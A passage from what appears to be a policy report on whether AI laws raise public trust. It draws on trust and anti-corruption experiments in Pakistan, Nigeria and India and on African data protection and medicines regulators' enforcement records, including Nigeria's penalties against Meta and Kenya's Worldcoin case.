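| Expected use (0–10) | 4.06 | +0.80 | 6.64 | −0.55 |
| Gift to the fund (rupees) | 104.8 | +15.4 | 104.0 | −10.4 |
| Investment (rupees) | 115.4 | +14.6 | 116.7 | −12.1 |
| Trust (0–10) | 4.86 | +0.87 | 6.53 | −0.24 |

Trust in the courts rose by almost a fifth. The men trusted panchayats more than courts by 1.67 points before the news and by 0.56 points afterwards.

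Some of the men may have told the surveyor what he seemed to want to hear. To test for this, surveyors told a separate group, chosen at random, only that they personally liked the state system. Men in that group said they were 0.28 points more likely to use the courts, about a third of the effect of the real news, but their gifts and investments hardly changed, so politeness does not explain the news's effect on those. The researchers did not ask this group about trust. If politeness accounted for a third of the change in trust too, the real gain would be nearer 0.6 than 0.9. The news still affected giving when the gift game was played with sealed envelopes, so that nobody could tell who had given what.

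The effect depended on whether the men believed the news. In 2019, some of them drew an envelope with a report from the state broadcaster, PTV, and others drew one with the same report from private channels, which villagers trust less. Men who read the PTV version raised their investment in court cases by 42.5 rupees, and those who read the private version raised it by 25.8. A new AI regulator that announces its own successes would also need people to believe the news, and in many countries the state broadcaster would be a poor choice to deliver it.

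The news also had about twice the effect in 2019 that it had in 2015. Acemoglu and colleagues think the reason is the Supreme Court, whose chief justice had spent the intervening years taking up around three high-profile cases a month on his own initiative, against bankers, property developers and public hospitals among others. But villagers' opinions of the courts before they heard the news had hardly changed between the two rounds. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, years of headlines about tough judges did little by themselves to raise trust in ordinary courts, though they made villagers readier to believe a specific claim about them. A data protection or AI regulator that fines one famous company might have a similar effect. However, this explanation is only a guess based on two survey rounds, and much else happened in Pakistan over those four years.

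The men's trust in panchayats fell even though the news had nothing to do with panchayats. Under Bayes' rule, used in the earlier example of a regulator's fine, news about one institution should not change a person's belief about another unless the person thinks that when one is good the other tends to be bad. Acemoglu and colleagues think that people adjust their beliefs to suit the institution they expect to use. In a version of the experiment with local sports clubs in place of panchayats, the men's opinion of the clubs, which don't compete with courts, did not fall. If the same happens with AI, people who rely on an app company's own complaints desk may come to think worse of the regulator than its work deserves.

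The study has limits as a guide to AI rules. It measured trust within minutes of the news and did not check whether the men later took a dispute to court. It left out women because pilot interviews suggested they had less direct experience of either institution. Most importantly, the men heard about cases that judges in Multan had already cleared, and everyone in the district had known the courts for years. A government that has just passed an AI law has no such results to report, and the men might have reacted quite differently to news of a new policy.

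### When messages about corruption backfire

News about an honest state can also do harm. Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021), in *The curse of good intentions*, tested five one-paragraph anti-corruption messages in Lagos, Nigeria, around the end of 2019. One message described how widespread corruption is, and the others described how religious leaders condemn it, how the Lagos State Government had succeeded in reducing it, how local communities can fight it, and how it steals ordinary people's taxes. A sixth group saw no message.

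Interviewers then recruited 1,200 people, 200 from each group, to play a game on a tablet. The player and a stranger elsewhere in the city supposedly started with $5 each. The player could keep the $5 or pay a $1.50 bribe to take the stranger's $5 as well, which left the player with $8.50 and the stranger with nothing. The stranger did not exist, but players learned this only at the end, and they kept their winnings.

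Among people who received no message, 41 per cent paid the bribe. After accounting for differences in poverty between the groups, Cheeseman and Peiffer found that the message about widespread corruption raised bribery by 13 percentage points and the message about religious leaders raised it by 10. The message about government success raised it by 8 points, which could be due to chance. The other two messages made almost no difference.

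The effects depended on what people already believed. Cheeseman and Peiffer split the players into the 57 per cent who thought corruption extremely common and the 43 per cent who were less pessimistic. Among the pessimists, four of the five messages clearly increased bribery, and the message about government success increased it by 13 points. Among the others, no message increased it, and the message about taxes reduced it by 15 points. They think that any mention of corruption reminds pessimists that everyone else pays, so refusing to pay looks pointless.

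This matters for a regulator that wants to publicise its record, because it probably most needs to win over the pessimists. As in the updating example, pessimists interpret the same news differently from others because they start with a different idea of what officials do. However, the outcome measured was bribery, and someone may pay a bribe because others do, without changing their opinion of the government.

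The message about government success was also an odd choice. It praised Babatunde Fashola, who had left the governor's office in 2015, more than four years before the experiment, and had since faced allegations of misusing public funds. A message about a serving official with a clean reputation might have worked better.

The groups were also small. With 200 people in each, a comparison has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 14 points or more. Once Cheeseman and Peiffer split the groups by pessimism, each had roughly 85 to 115 people, and the threshold rises to about 20 points. Statistically significant effects in groups this small tend to be overestimates. The 15-point drop after the message about taxes is the result most in need of replication, because it is the only one that gives much reason to think a campaign would work.

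Cheeseman and Peiffer summarise a survey experiment with 1,000 people in Jakarta that bears more directly on trust in government. Peiffer found that four quite different messages about corruption all made people less proud of the government's efforts to fight it and less confident that citizens could easily join in. In Lagos, Cheeseman (2022) studied whether such messages also make people less willing to pay tax, and argues in *Why efforts to fight corruption can undermine the social contract* that they can.

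An experiment in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, is more encouraging for regulators that depend on complaints. Peiffer and Walton tested four messages on more than 1,500 people, and the one that presented corruption as a local problem made people more favourable to reporting it. The messages about religious leaders, the law, and how common corruption is had no such effect. A message about a loan app that cheated people in the next town might therefore bring in more complaints than one about AI ethics.

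Good news about the state raised trust in Punjab but seems to have encouraged bribery in Lagos. This may be because the news in Punjab gave a figure for speed, which villagers could accept without thinking about corruption. The safest advice to an AI regulator would be to report what it has done for people, such as how many complaints it resolved and how quickly, and to avoid campaigns about how badly companies and officials behave. That advice comes from comparing two studies with different outcomes, so it needs its own test.

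### Changing enforcement in Gujarat

Unlike these experiments, a study by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed how an institution operated. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. At about half of them, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sending other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

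Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, apparently because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. All the changes were introduced together, so the main comparison cannot show which had the largest effect.

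Kazakhstan's AI law requires audits of some high-risk systems, and the Gujarat result suggests that who picks and pays the auditors could matter as much as the requirement. If a bank chooses the firm that audits its credit-scoring system, the firm has a reason to find nothing wrong. Fixing this is fairly cheap, because the companies can still pay for the audits through a common fund. In the compliance condition, honest audits raise p, the chance that the regulator detects a violation, without requiring more inspectors.

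Increasing inspections had a much smaller effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports an experiment on 960 factories in Gujarat that doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors already had a good idea of which factories were dirtiest and visited some of them up to ten times a year, while half of all factories got less than one visit. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. The researchers estimate that a visit chosen by the regulator cuts pollution three times as much as a random one.

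This result complicates the usual advice to weak regulators, which is to hire more inspectors and take away their discretion so that they can't sell favours. In Gujarat, the inspectors' judgement was more useful than extra visits. An AI regulator with a dozen officials might do better to let them pursue the systems they suspect than to check every company. But its officials would need to know the industry as well as Gujarat's inspectors know its factories, because someone with no background in machine learning can't guess which credit-scoring system is likely to be unfair. Discretion is also more dangerous where officials use it to punish a patron's rivals.

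Both studies measured what auditors reported and what factories emitted, so their results concern compliance, not trust. People living near the factories may have breathed slightly cleaner air without knowing why. Honest audits could even have lowered trust if the regulator had published them, because the reported share of factories breaking the particulate limit would have jumped from 7 per cent to about 59 per cent. Newspaper readers would have thought standards had suddenly collapsed, when the air was actually improving. A newly competent AI regulator could easily face the same problem, since it would find violations that its predecessor had missed.

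### An experiment that would settle the question for AI

These studies support a narrower claim than the usual case for AI laws. People in a country with a weak state trust an institution more, at least briefly, when they hear specific news of its performance from a source they believe. Better-designed enforcement also makes companies behave better, whether or not the public notices. No researcher has tested whether passing a rule raises trust before anyone enforces it.

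The missing experiment would take adults in a country with an AI law and a functioning regulator, perhaps a data protection authority that already oversees automated decisions, and divide them at random into five groups:

| Group | What people learn |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | The law exists |
| C | The law exists, and how few staff the regulator has |
| D | The law exists, and the regulator has fined a company for breaking it |
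| E | As in D, but the company has close ties to the government |

Everything participants are told would have to be true, as it was in Pakistan. The difference between A and B would show whether a law builds trust by itself. If trust were higher in B than in A but dropped back in C, that would mean people had assumed the law was enforced, and the trust they gained from it was unwarranted. The difference between B and D would show what an enforcement record adds. E would test whether people give a regulator more credit for fining a well-connected company, as the updating example predicts.

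The researchers would need to ask about corruption before giving anyone the information, so that they could compare pessimists with others without the problem that makes the Lagos results uncertain. They should measure trust in the regulator separately from trust in AI, and observe behaviour, such as whether people file a complaint when offered the form or let a loan app read their contacts. Asking again six months later would show whether the effects last, which the Pakistani study could not show.

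Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 8,000 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the share who trust the regulator. Showing that a message works differently on pessimists would take roughly four times as many. That is expensive, but it may be feasible for a large research team, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed over 14,000 people in seven countries. A cheaper start would be to add an enforcement feature to a conjoint experiment like theirs, with proposals that promise no inspectors, a few or many.

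Combining this design with the one from Gujarat would be even better. Among lenders that use AI, a regulator would choose some at random to inspect more closely, and would publish its findings in some districts but not in others. Researchers could then compare people's trust with how fairly the lenders' systems treated them. Of the three designs, only this one could show whether enforcement produces warranted trust, but it needs a regulator with enough staff to carry out the inspections, which is the hardest part to arrange in the countries where the question matters most.

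## The record of data protection authorities

Nobody has run such an experiment on an AI regulator, but dozens of African countries have spent years enforcing, or failing to enforce, a similar kind of law. Data protection laws govern how companies and public bodies collect and use information about people. Most of those in Africa are recent, and many borrow concepts from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), much as newer AI bills borrow from the EU's AI Act. These data protection laws also apply to foreign technology companies that have far more lawyers than the regulators do. The same authorities may end up overseeing AI, and some have started. In 2025, for example, Nigeria's data protection regulator ordered Meta to assess how its algorithms affect human rights.

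Future AI regulators will probably enforce their rules less effectively than data protection authorities have. An official can often tell from a sign-up screen whether a company asked for consent, but auditing a credit-scoring model is much harder, so the probability of detecting a violation (p in the compliance condition) is likely to be lower for AI.

### Laws and working authorities

CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, keeps a map of African data protection laws. In April 2026, CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* counted 44 countries with a law and 37 with a working authority, so seven had a law but no working authority to enforce it. The summary beside the map instead gives seven countries with no general law and "a further 17" without a fully working authority, which would leave only 30 of the 54 countries with one. Most likely, the 17 are all the countries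 without a working authority, and the seven are those with a law but no authority. Raji (2026), in *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa*, also counts about 44 laws, as of December 2025.

The number of laws has grown quickly. Juma and Faturoti (2025), in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, counted 36 in January 2024. The authorities seem to be catching up. Abdulrauf, in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*, cites a 2020 count in which 15 of the 32 African countries with data protection laws had not yet set up or appointed an authority. That is 47 per cent, compared with 16 per cent on the 2026 figures. The two counts may use different definitions, and an authority can count as "operational" with little more than a commissioner and an office. Still, the trend gives some support to passing the law first, since most governments did eventually set up an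 authority.

Some countries have been very slow to set up a data protection authority. Lesotho's parliament passed a Data Protection Act in 2011 that provides for a Data Protection Commission, and more than ten years later the government had still not set up the commission. Lesotho would therefore be a good place to study whether a law can build trust without enforcement, but no survey appears to have asked people there whether they know the law exists.

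### Kenya and Nigeria compared

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 created the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, and Nigeria's Act of 2023 created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. Before 2023, Nigeria relied on a regulation from its information technology agency, and powerful organisations disputed that it bound them. The table shows how Juma and Faturoti describe the two regimes.

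| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | For major organisations, 10 million naira or 2% of gross revenue, whichever is higher |
| Deadline for complaints | 90 days | 45 days from a "pre-action conference", with no deadline for holding one |
| Funding | Direct from the National Assembly | Through other regulators |
| Leadership | Commissioner, appointed with parliamentary oversight | Commissioner, subordinate to a council |
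| Total fines in 2023 | About US$124,700 | Over 350 million naira |

Because Kenya's cap is the lower of two amounts, no company with a turnover above 500 million shillings (about US$4 million) can be fined more than 5 million shillings (roughly US$39,000). For a company with a turnover of 10 billion shillings, that is 0.05 per cent of turnover, while the Nigerian formula would allow a fine forty times as large. With a maximum fine this low, even the capable regulator in the earlier example could deter only companies that save less than about US$17,500 by breaking the law. Juma and Faturoti worry that companies will treat the fines as an operating cost, and suggest adding a daily fine for violations that continue.

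Kenya's authority nevertheless issued the most decisions in 2023 among the African authorities that Juma and Faturoti reviewed, ruling against schools, lenders, entertainment venues and others. Its fines that year totalled less than the US$150,000 that Angola's regulator fined a single telecom company, Africell. Nigeria's total is worth between US$400,000 and US$750,000, depending on which month's exchange rate one uses, because the naira fell sharply during the year. It is unclear how much of these fines Kenya or Nigeria collected.

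Loan apps best show how both regulators work because they draw complaints from ordinary people. Kenya's commissioner received over 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555, of which 54 per cent concerned digital lending. The office audited 40 lenders and issued at least three penalty notices. One went to Mulla Pride, which had bombarded people with calls and texts demanding repayment of loans that others had taken out, and had threatened to make it worse. The commissioner received six complaints about the company in 40 days and fined it 2,975,000 shillings, about 60 per cent of the maximum.

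Nigeria had over 400 reported cases involving lending apps. By the end of 2023 it had approved about 203 lenders and delisted 47. Delisting is probably a worse penalty for an app business than a fine. The Nigerian commission publishes little about individual cases, but its annual report outlines one in which a lender broke into a defaulting borrower's phone data and sent confidential information about him to other people. When the commission called the firm to a conference, the firm denied being a lender and said the phone numbers were not its own. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a voice-cloning scam, because someone would first have to establish who ran the system.

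Juma and Faturoti conclude that Kenya has made measurable progress while Nigeria is still struggling with the basics. That seems right for 2023, but Nigeria's commission was only months old then. Kenya's office also started weakly. It lacked money and staff in its early years, and some organisations broke the law because they expected enforcement to be minimal or symbolic. The compliance condition predicts such violations when p is low, and they also show that firms noticed the weakness sooner than the public did. Kenya has since begun opening regional offices.

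### How independent the regulators are

A data protection authority has to rule against ministries and large companies, so independence matters more for it than for an agency such as a weather service. Abdulrauf reports the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf's list of features that international standards most often treat as signs of independence. They include a basis in legislation, freedom to investigate without anyone's direction, a fixed term of office and removal only for defined reasons. Greenleaf also lists features that the standards mention less often, such as a budget set independently of the executive.

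Kenya and Nigeria now both have the first feature, which Nigeria lacked before 2023. Both have a problem with the second, because their laws let a minister issue directives that the authority must follow. Kenya does better on funding. Nigeria's commission is funded through other regulators, some of which it may need to investigate or disagree with. Its commissioner is also secretary to the council that oversees the commission, and Juma and Faturoti would make the commissioner the council's chair.

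Kenya's office has been described as having fairly high autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's power to direct it. Perhaps the minister has seldom used that power. An authority can act independently for years because nobody has tried to stop it, and citizens would learn the limits of its independence only when it fined someone the government wanted to protect.

Both authorities also depend on fines for part of their income. Like the rewards in the enforcement models, this could keep them active but also tempt them to invent violations, and it gives the companies they fine a reason to accuse them of doing so. Abdulrauf notes that the GDPR instead requires a separate public budget large enough for the authority's work.

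### What happened to Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Several regulators and private claimants in Nigeria have taken action against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over its use of personal data and its advertising, with very different results.

| Who acted | What they sought or imposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and consumer commission | US$220 million | Tribunal upheld it in April 2025; Meta was seeking a settlement in September 2026 |
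| Data protection commission | US$32.8 million and eight orders | Commission withdrew the orders in a settlement in October 2025 |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira | Court voided it in June 2026 |
| Private claimants in Lagos | US$200 million | Court awarded US$100,000 in September 2026; Meta can appeal |
| Private claimant in Delta State | US$25 million | Court dismissed the claim in September 2026 |

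Raji and others cite the largest penalty, against Meta, as data protection enforcement, but it came from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), after a 38-month investigation run jointly with the data protection regulator. In 2025 the competition tribunal ruled for the commission on almost every issue, including whether Meta had a fair hearing, and struck out only one of the commission's orders, according to the FCCPC (2025). The commission had an interest in presenting the result this way, but the tribunal did review the case and uphold the penalty. Seventeen months later Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

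The data protection commission's own case against Meta went much worse. After a 17-month investigation, the commission announced a US$32.8 million "remedial fee" in February 2025, about 55 cents for each of the more than 60 million Nigerians whose data was at issue. It also ordered Meta to ask for specific consent before using personal data for behavioural advertising, to stop sending data abroad without approval and to stop collecting data about people who do not use its platforms. Meta sued, arguing that the commission had denied it due process, and threatened to shut down its services in Nigeria.

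On 3 October 2025, the day the court was due to rule, both sides said they were settling. A month later the court turned their agreement into a judgment. The terms stayed private until the newspaper Premium Times obtained the papers. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) reports that the commission set aside its orders and released Meta from all claims in the case, and that Meta admitted nothing. Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection measures and to process data lawfully, which the law already required. The commission can still act on future violations, but it cannot reopen this case.

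The commission disputes that it gave up the money. In BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue*, its spokesperson said that it had reduced the penalty and that Meta had paid part of it to the government, but nobody has disclosed the amount. The rest became awareness campaigns on Facebook, a translation of the data protection act into local languages and further projects. The commission's account is hard to reconcile with the agreement as Premium Times reported it, in which Meta's only financial obligation was to pay the commission's lawyers. Either the commission is wrong or Meta paid something outside the agreement. An association of data privacy lawyers has argued that the commission had no power to bargain the penalty away, and has threatened to sue.

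In June 2026 the commission launched the two-year programme that Meta had promised to support, which includes training for companies' data protection officers and campaigns for vulnerable groups (allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026)). The commission says the settlement does not limit its powers. Training will be useful in a country with few specialists, but a regulator that relies on Meta for part of its public education work may find it awkward to investigate the company again during those two years. Campaigns on Facebook are also unlikely to teach people much about Facebook's violations.

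A private lawsuit then led to the finding that the commission had abandoned. A rights organisation and five individuals applied to the High Court of Lagos State, and in September 2026 the judge held that Meta had breached the data protection act and the constitutional right to privacy. He decided that accepting Meta's terms of service is not the same as agreeing to advertising based on a personal profile. The $100,000 award was 0.05 per cent of what the claimants wanted, and judgment came 254 days after they filed (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The commission's investigation alone had taken twice as long. The judge also gave Meta until 20 November 2026 to file an affidavit showing that its Nigerian operations comply with the act.

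The Lagos claimants had a specialist privacy lawyer and an organisation behind them. In the same month, a woman in Delta State lost a US$25 million suit against Meta because she did not provide enough evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). The right to sue without waiting for a regulator is therefore most useful to people who have help.

In the compliance condition, these cases mostly concern q, the chance that a penalty survives the courts and the state collects it. The advertising regulator lost in court because it had exceeded its statutory powers and had not given Facebook's Nigerian company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. The consumer commission survived an appeal partly because it had followed its procedures. An AI regulator could apply this lesson fairly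 cheaply, since a proper hearing costs less than hiring people who can audit a model.

### Worldcoin and the Kenyan courts

Worldcoin scans people's irises to give them a digital proof that they are human, and in 2023 it was paying Kenyans in cryptocurrency to sign up. Kenya's data protection commissioner cancelled Worldcoin's registration certificates that September, according to Nation's *Worldcoin intrigues of data privacy*. By then the company had sent Kenyans' biometric data to servers in Germany and other countries without the commissioner's authorisation.

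The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates on constitutional rights, took the case to court. On 5 May 2025 the High Court held that consent given in exchange for cryptocurrency was invalid, and quashed the approvals that had let Worldcoin process the data (allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*). The court also found that the company had skipped the required impact assessment. It gave Worldcoin seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision (CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection*).

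The commissioner confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months later (Katiba Institute's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*). In her notice, quoted by Kagonye (2026) in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, she says the company has deleted all the biometric data it collected from Kenyan citizens. Outsiders cannot check this because nobody can inspect every server that might hold a copy, so the value of the result to the public depends on how much people already trust her office.

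Even so, this is the clearest success in the African record. The remedy matched the harm, and it applied to a foreign company with a well-known founder, Sam Altman of OpenAI. But success required a regulator, a court and a campaigning organisation, and the regulator had initially registered the company.

### When the offender is the state

The Huduma Namba was a Kenyan identity scheme that would have put residents' biometric data into one database and given each of them a single number for public services. Registration began in 2019, before Kenya had a data protection act. Human rights groups sued, partly because they feared that minorities who already struggled to get identity documents would lose access to services. In January 2020 the High Court let the scheme continue only if the government first adopted a proper regulatory framework, and barred the government from collecting DNA and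 GPS coordinates.

The government started issuing cards in November 2020, the month the first data protection commissioner took office. The Katiba Institute went to court again, and in October 2021 a High Court judge ruled the roll-out unlawful because the state had not carried out the impact assessment required by the new act. After the 2022 election a new administration replaced the scheme with Maisha Namba, which campaigners also challenged in court.

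Within two years of the act's passage, the courts had used it to stop Huduma Namba, one of the government's largest projects. The commissioner did not bring the case, and in 2020 there had been no commissioner to bring it. Juma and Faturoti deliberately leave the courts out of their comparison, so it understates how much enforcement Kenyans have seen and credits most of what remains to the commissioner's office. A person who trusts the regulator because of the Huduma Namba ruling has trusted the wrong institution, but is right to believe that someone will enforce the law.

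South Africa provides a more direct test of a regulator. In 2023 its Information Regulator issued only one infringement notice, fining the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development US$279,000. The fine is a weak deterrent, because taxpayers fund the department and no official loses anything personally. But like the fine on a company close to the ruling party in the updating example, it should raise people's belief that the regulator is effective, at least if they hear of it.

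Neither Kenya's nor Nigeria's record includes a comparable fine. Both countries' data protection laws exempt processing for national security, and Juma and Faturoti say that governments can use such exemptions to hide surveillance. Kazakhstan's AI law has the same weakness. People who worry more about the police than about Facebook may find little in years of Kenyan and Nigerian decisions to reassure them.

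### What the public noticed

No published study appears to measure whether Kenyans or Nigerians trust their data protection authority, or whether any of these cases changed that trust. Fines do not measure trust either, so the remaining evidence is indirect.

Most people probably know little about these authorities. Juma and Faturoti give no figures but describe low awareness in both countries, especially in rural areas, where many people don't know they have data protection rights and those who do often lack the means to use them. Okoro and colleagues heard much the same from the Nigerian lawyers they questioned.

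Complaint numbers are better evidence, since people don't complain to an office they have never heard of, and few bother if they expect no answer. Kenya's commissioner formally accepted about 300 complaints about digital lenders, while Nigeria, which has roughly four times as many people, had just over 400 reported cases. The Kenyan rate per person is about three times as high. Kenyans may expect more from their regulator, perhaps partly because of its 90-day deadline for resolving complaints, or Kenyan lenders may have behaved worse. The figures may also count different things over different periods.

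The subject of the complaints matters more than the number. Many people complained about lenders who called their relatives and threatened to shame them, because the calls made the harassment obvious. People get no such sign when an advertising system profiles them or a scoring model gives them a lower score, and it took a 17-month investigation to bring the charge of unlawful profiling against Meta. Complaints will therefore help an AI regulator find fraud and harassment, but little else.

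News travels unevenly as well, and the Meta settlement shows how that could leave people with unwarranted trust. Take the citizen from the updating example, whose belief that the regulator is effective stood at 0.56 after she saw a fine. Suppose that an effective regulator has a 0.3 chance of later giving up its orders in a private deal, and an ineffective one has a 0.8 chance. If she hears about the deal, her belief becomes

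(0.56 × 0.3) / (0.56 × 0.3 + 0.44 × 0.8) = 0.17 / 0.52 = 0.33

and she is almost back at the 0.3 she started with. If she hears only about the fine, she stays at 0.56. The commission announced the fine in February 2025 and kept the terms of the settlement private, so many Nigerians may well be in the second position. These numbers are invented, and a survey could find out what people actually heard.

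*WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation* (Howell, 2025) examines privacy law and trust across countries. Bronwyn Howell, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, used a 2023 Ipsos survey in 31 countries that asked whether people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. This trust was about 6 per cent higher in EU countries, after controlling for how democratic each country is, and lower in more democratic countries. Because people disagree about how well the GDPR works, Howell argues that the presence of regulation alone seems to change perceptions. Her longer study, *WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025), suggests that AI rules might reassure people in rich democracies even if the rules did not make users safer.

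If that were true of poorer countries, the answer to this report's question would be yes. But the analysis compares EU members with all other countries, not countries that have privacy laws with countries that don't. It counts Britain, Brazil and South Africa as non-members, although Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU and the other two have their own privacy laws. EU members also share many other things that might make people trust companies with their data. The GDPR is enforced by working regulators who have imposed very large fines, so the result cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of enforcement. The survey also did not include Kenya or Nigeria.

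African countries could support a better test because they passed their laws and opened their authorities in different years, often with a long gap between the two. Researchers could compare how trust changed after a country passed its law with how it changed after the authority opened, using countries that had not yet reached each stage as controls. If trust rose after the law passed but not after the authority opened, Howell's argument would hold outside the EU. Afrobarometer already surveys people across the continent, but it would need to ask about data protection, and it is too late to collect answers from before the authority opened in the 37 countries where one is already working.

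### Strength or selectivity

One reading of large fines on foreign companies is that they show a regulator's strength. Meta can afford the best lawyers in the country and can credibly threaten to leave, taking with it services that small businesses rely on. A regulator that beats such a company in a tribunal, as the consumer commission did, has shown competence and nerve, and can presumably fine a local bank too.

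On the second reading, a foreign company is the safe target because it has no voters and probably no relatives in the cabinet. Fining it brings in dollars and public approval, while a commissioner who fines a ministry or a bank close to the president could lose her job. People who think this way will give the regulator little credit for the Meta penalties.

Nigeria's US$32.8 million demand from Meta was at least forty times all the fines its regulator imposed in 2023, but this doesn't settle whether enforcement was selective, because the law ties fines to revenue and Meta's is enormous. Nigeria also acted against local firms, since the 2023 fines fell on banks and other institutions and the delisted lenders were small apps. Kenya's many small decisions against schools, lenders and venues are less impressive but harder to call selective.

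The outcome of the data protection commission's case doesn't fit either reading very well. A regulator that only wanted money would not have given up most of it in exchange for awareness campaigns, and a strong one would at least have kept its orders on consent. The commission's spokesperson said it wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses", which sounds more like a government that was afraid of losing Meta. Vilas Dhar gives this kind of weak bargaining power as a reason why AI frameworks in the Global South stay non-binding. If he is right, the same pressure can also weaken the enforcement of a binding law, after the public has heard about the fine.

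Tracy Keshi, who works on technology policy at a Nigerian journalism centre, told Premium Times that the settlement with Meta weakened the commission's position and that large companies might learn from it that they can negotiate penalties away. She also said the commission had shown it could get a major platform to negotiate. The commission could remove some of the doubt about the settlement by publishing how much Meta paid.

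## The record of medicines regulators

Medicines are a closer parallel to AI than data protection is, because people who buy a bad medicine usually can't tell what it did to them, while people who complained to data protection authorities could usually see what a lender had done. Medicines regulators also have a longer record, and anyone can check part of it by buying pills and testing them.

Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, asked ten people in Uganda to examine packs of malaria medicine and pick out the fakes. The inspectors knew what share of the packs was fake, but their guesses explained only 3 per cent of the variation in quality. Price did not help either, because fake and authentic drugs sold for similar amounts. Buyers also learn little from taking the medicine, since many fevers that people treat as malaria have another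 cause. In Kenya, only 38 per cent of adults who sought malaria treatment at a drug shop had the disease. Someone who takes a fake pill for a fever that would have passed anyway will recover and may go back to the same shop.

A buyer has to trust the seller, trust the regulator that supervises the seller, or find a way to test the medicine. The regulator gives buyers in rural Uganda little basis for trust. In one survey of 215 drug shops there, 88 per cent had no licence or had an owner who did not know whether the shop had one.

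### How WHO grades regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool. According to the Gates Foundation, which supported its development, the tool has about 300 indicators in nine categories, such as licensing, inspections, laboratory testing and monitoring of side effects. Assessors use them to place a country on a scale of four maturity levels, which WHO (2019) adapted from a general standard for quality management. A country at level 1 has some elements of a regulatory system, and a country at level 2 performs part of the essential work. A country at level 3 has a stable, well-functioning system, and a country at level 4 has an advanced system that keeps improving. WHO rates the regulation of medicines and of vaccine manufacturing separately.

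In April 2022, 56 of 194 countries were at level 3 or above. Six more African countries have joined them since, most recently Mozambique in August 2026. Mozambique is the tenth in Africa, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to a WHO press release on WebWire, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

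Rwanda and Ghana are on this list, although neither had opened its promised AI office by April 2026. Kenya is missing from it, even though its data protection commissioner is among the most active in Africa. Beja reports in *Kenya in a drive to attain WHO medicine production level* that the country's Pharmacy and Poisons Board was still aiming for level 3 by December 2026. A country's success with one regulator is evidently a poor guide to its success with another.

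The benchmarking tool is harder to satisfy with paperwork than the AI indices are, because assessors look at whether a regulator inspects, tests and follows up. Governments that want to export vaccines also have a financial reason to build a regulator that works, because WHO will not prequalify a vaccine developed in a country below level 3, and many international buyers rely on prequalification. Governments get no comparable reward for a working AI regulator.

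But level 3 does not mean that the medicines on sale are of good quality. Nigeria reached it in March 2022. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* (Gabel, Lächele and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25.4 per cent of 260 samples of 13 common medicines, bought in two south-eastern states between July 2021 and June 2022, failed laboratory tests. The researchers did not choose the sellers at random, so the national figure may differ. Licensed sellers did no better overall than the open markets, although all four clearly fake samples came from the markets. A licence seems to have protected buyers from fraud but not from poor manufacturing.

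### Nigeria's campaign against fake drugs

Nigeria founded its National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control (NAFDAC) in 1993. Three years earlier, contaminated paracetamol syrup had killed at least 109 children, according to The Sun Nigeria's *NAFDAC, regulatory failure and poison in the marketplace* (2026). The agency did little until 2001, when Dora Akunyili, a professor of pharmacology, took over.

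The Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *WHO launches taskforce to fight counterfeit drugs* (2006) describes how Akunyili inherited officers who extorted money from honest manufacturers and took bribes from counterfeiters. Polinsky and Shavell model both of these abuses. Akunyili fired the most corrupt officers and offered the others better working conditions and training abroad. By her own estimate, corruption fell "to almost zero".

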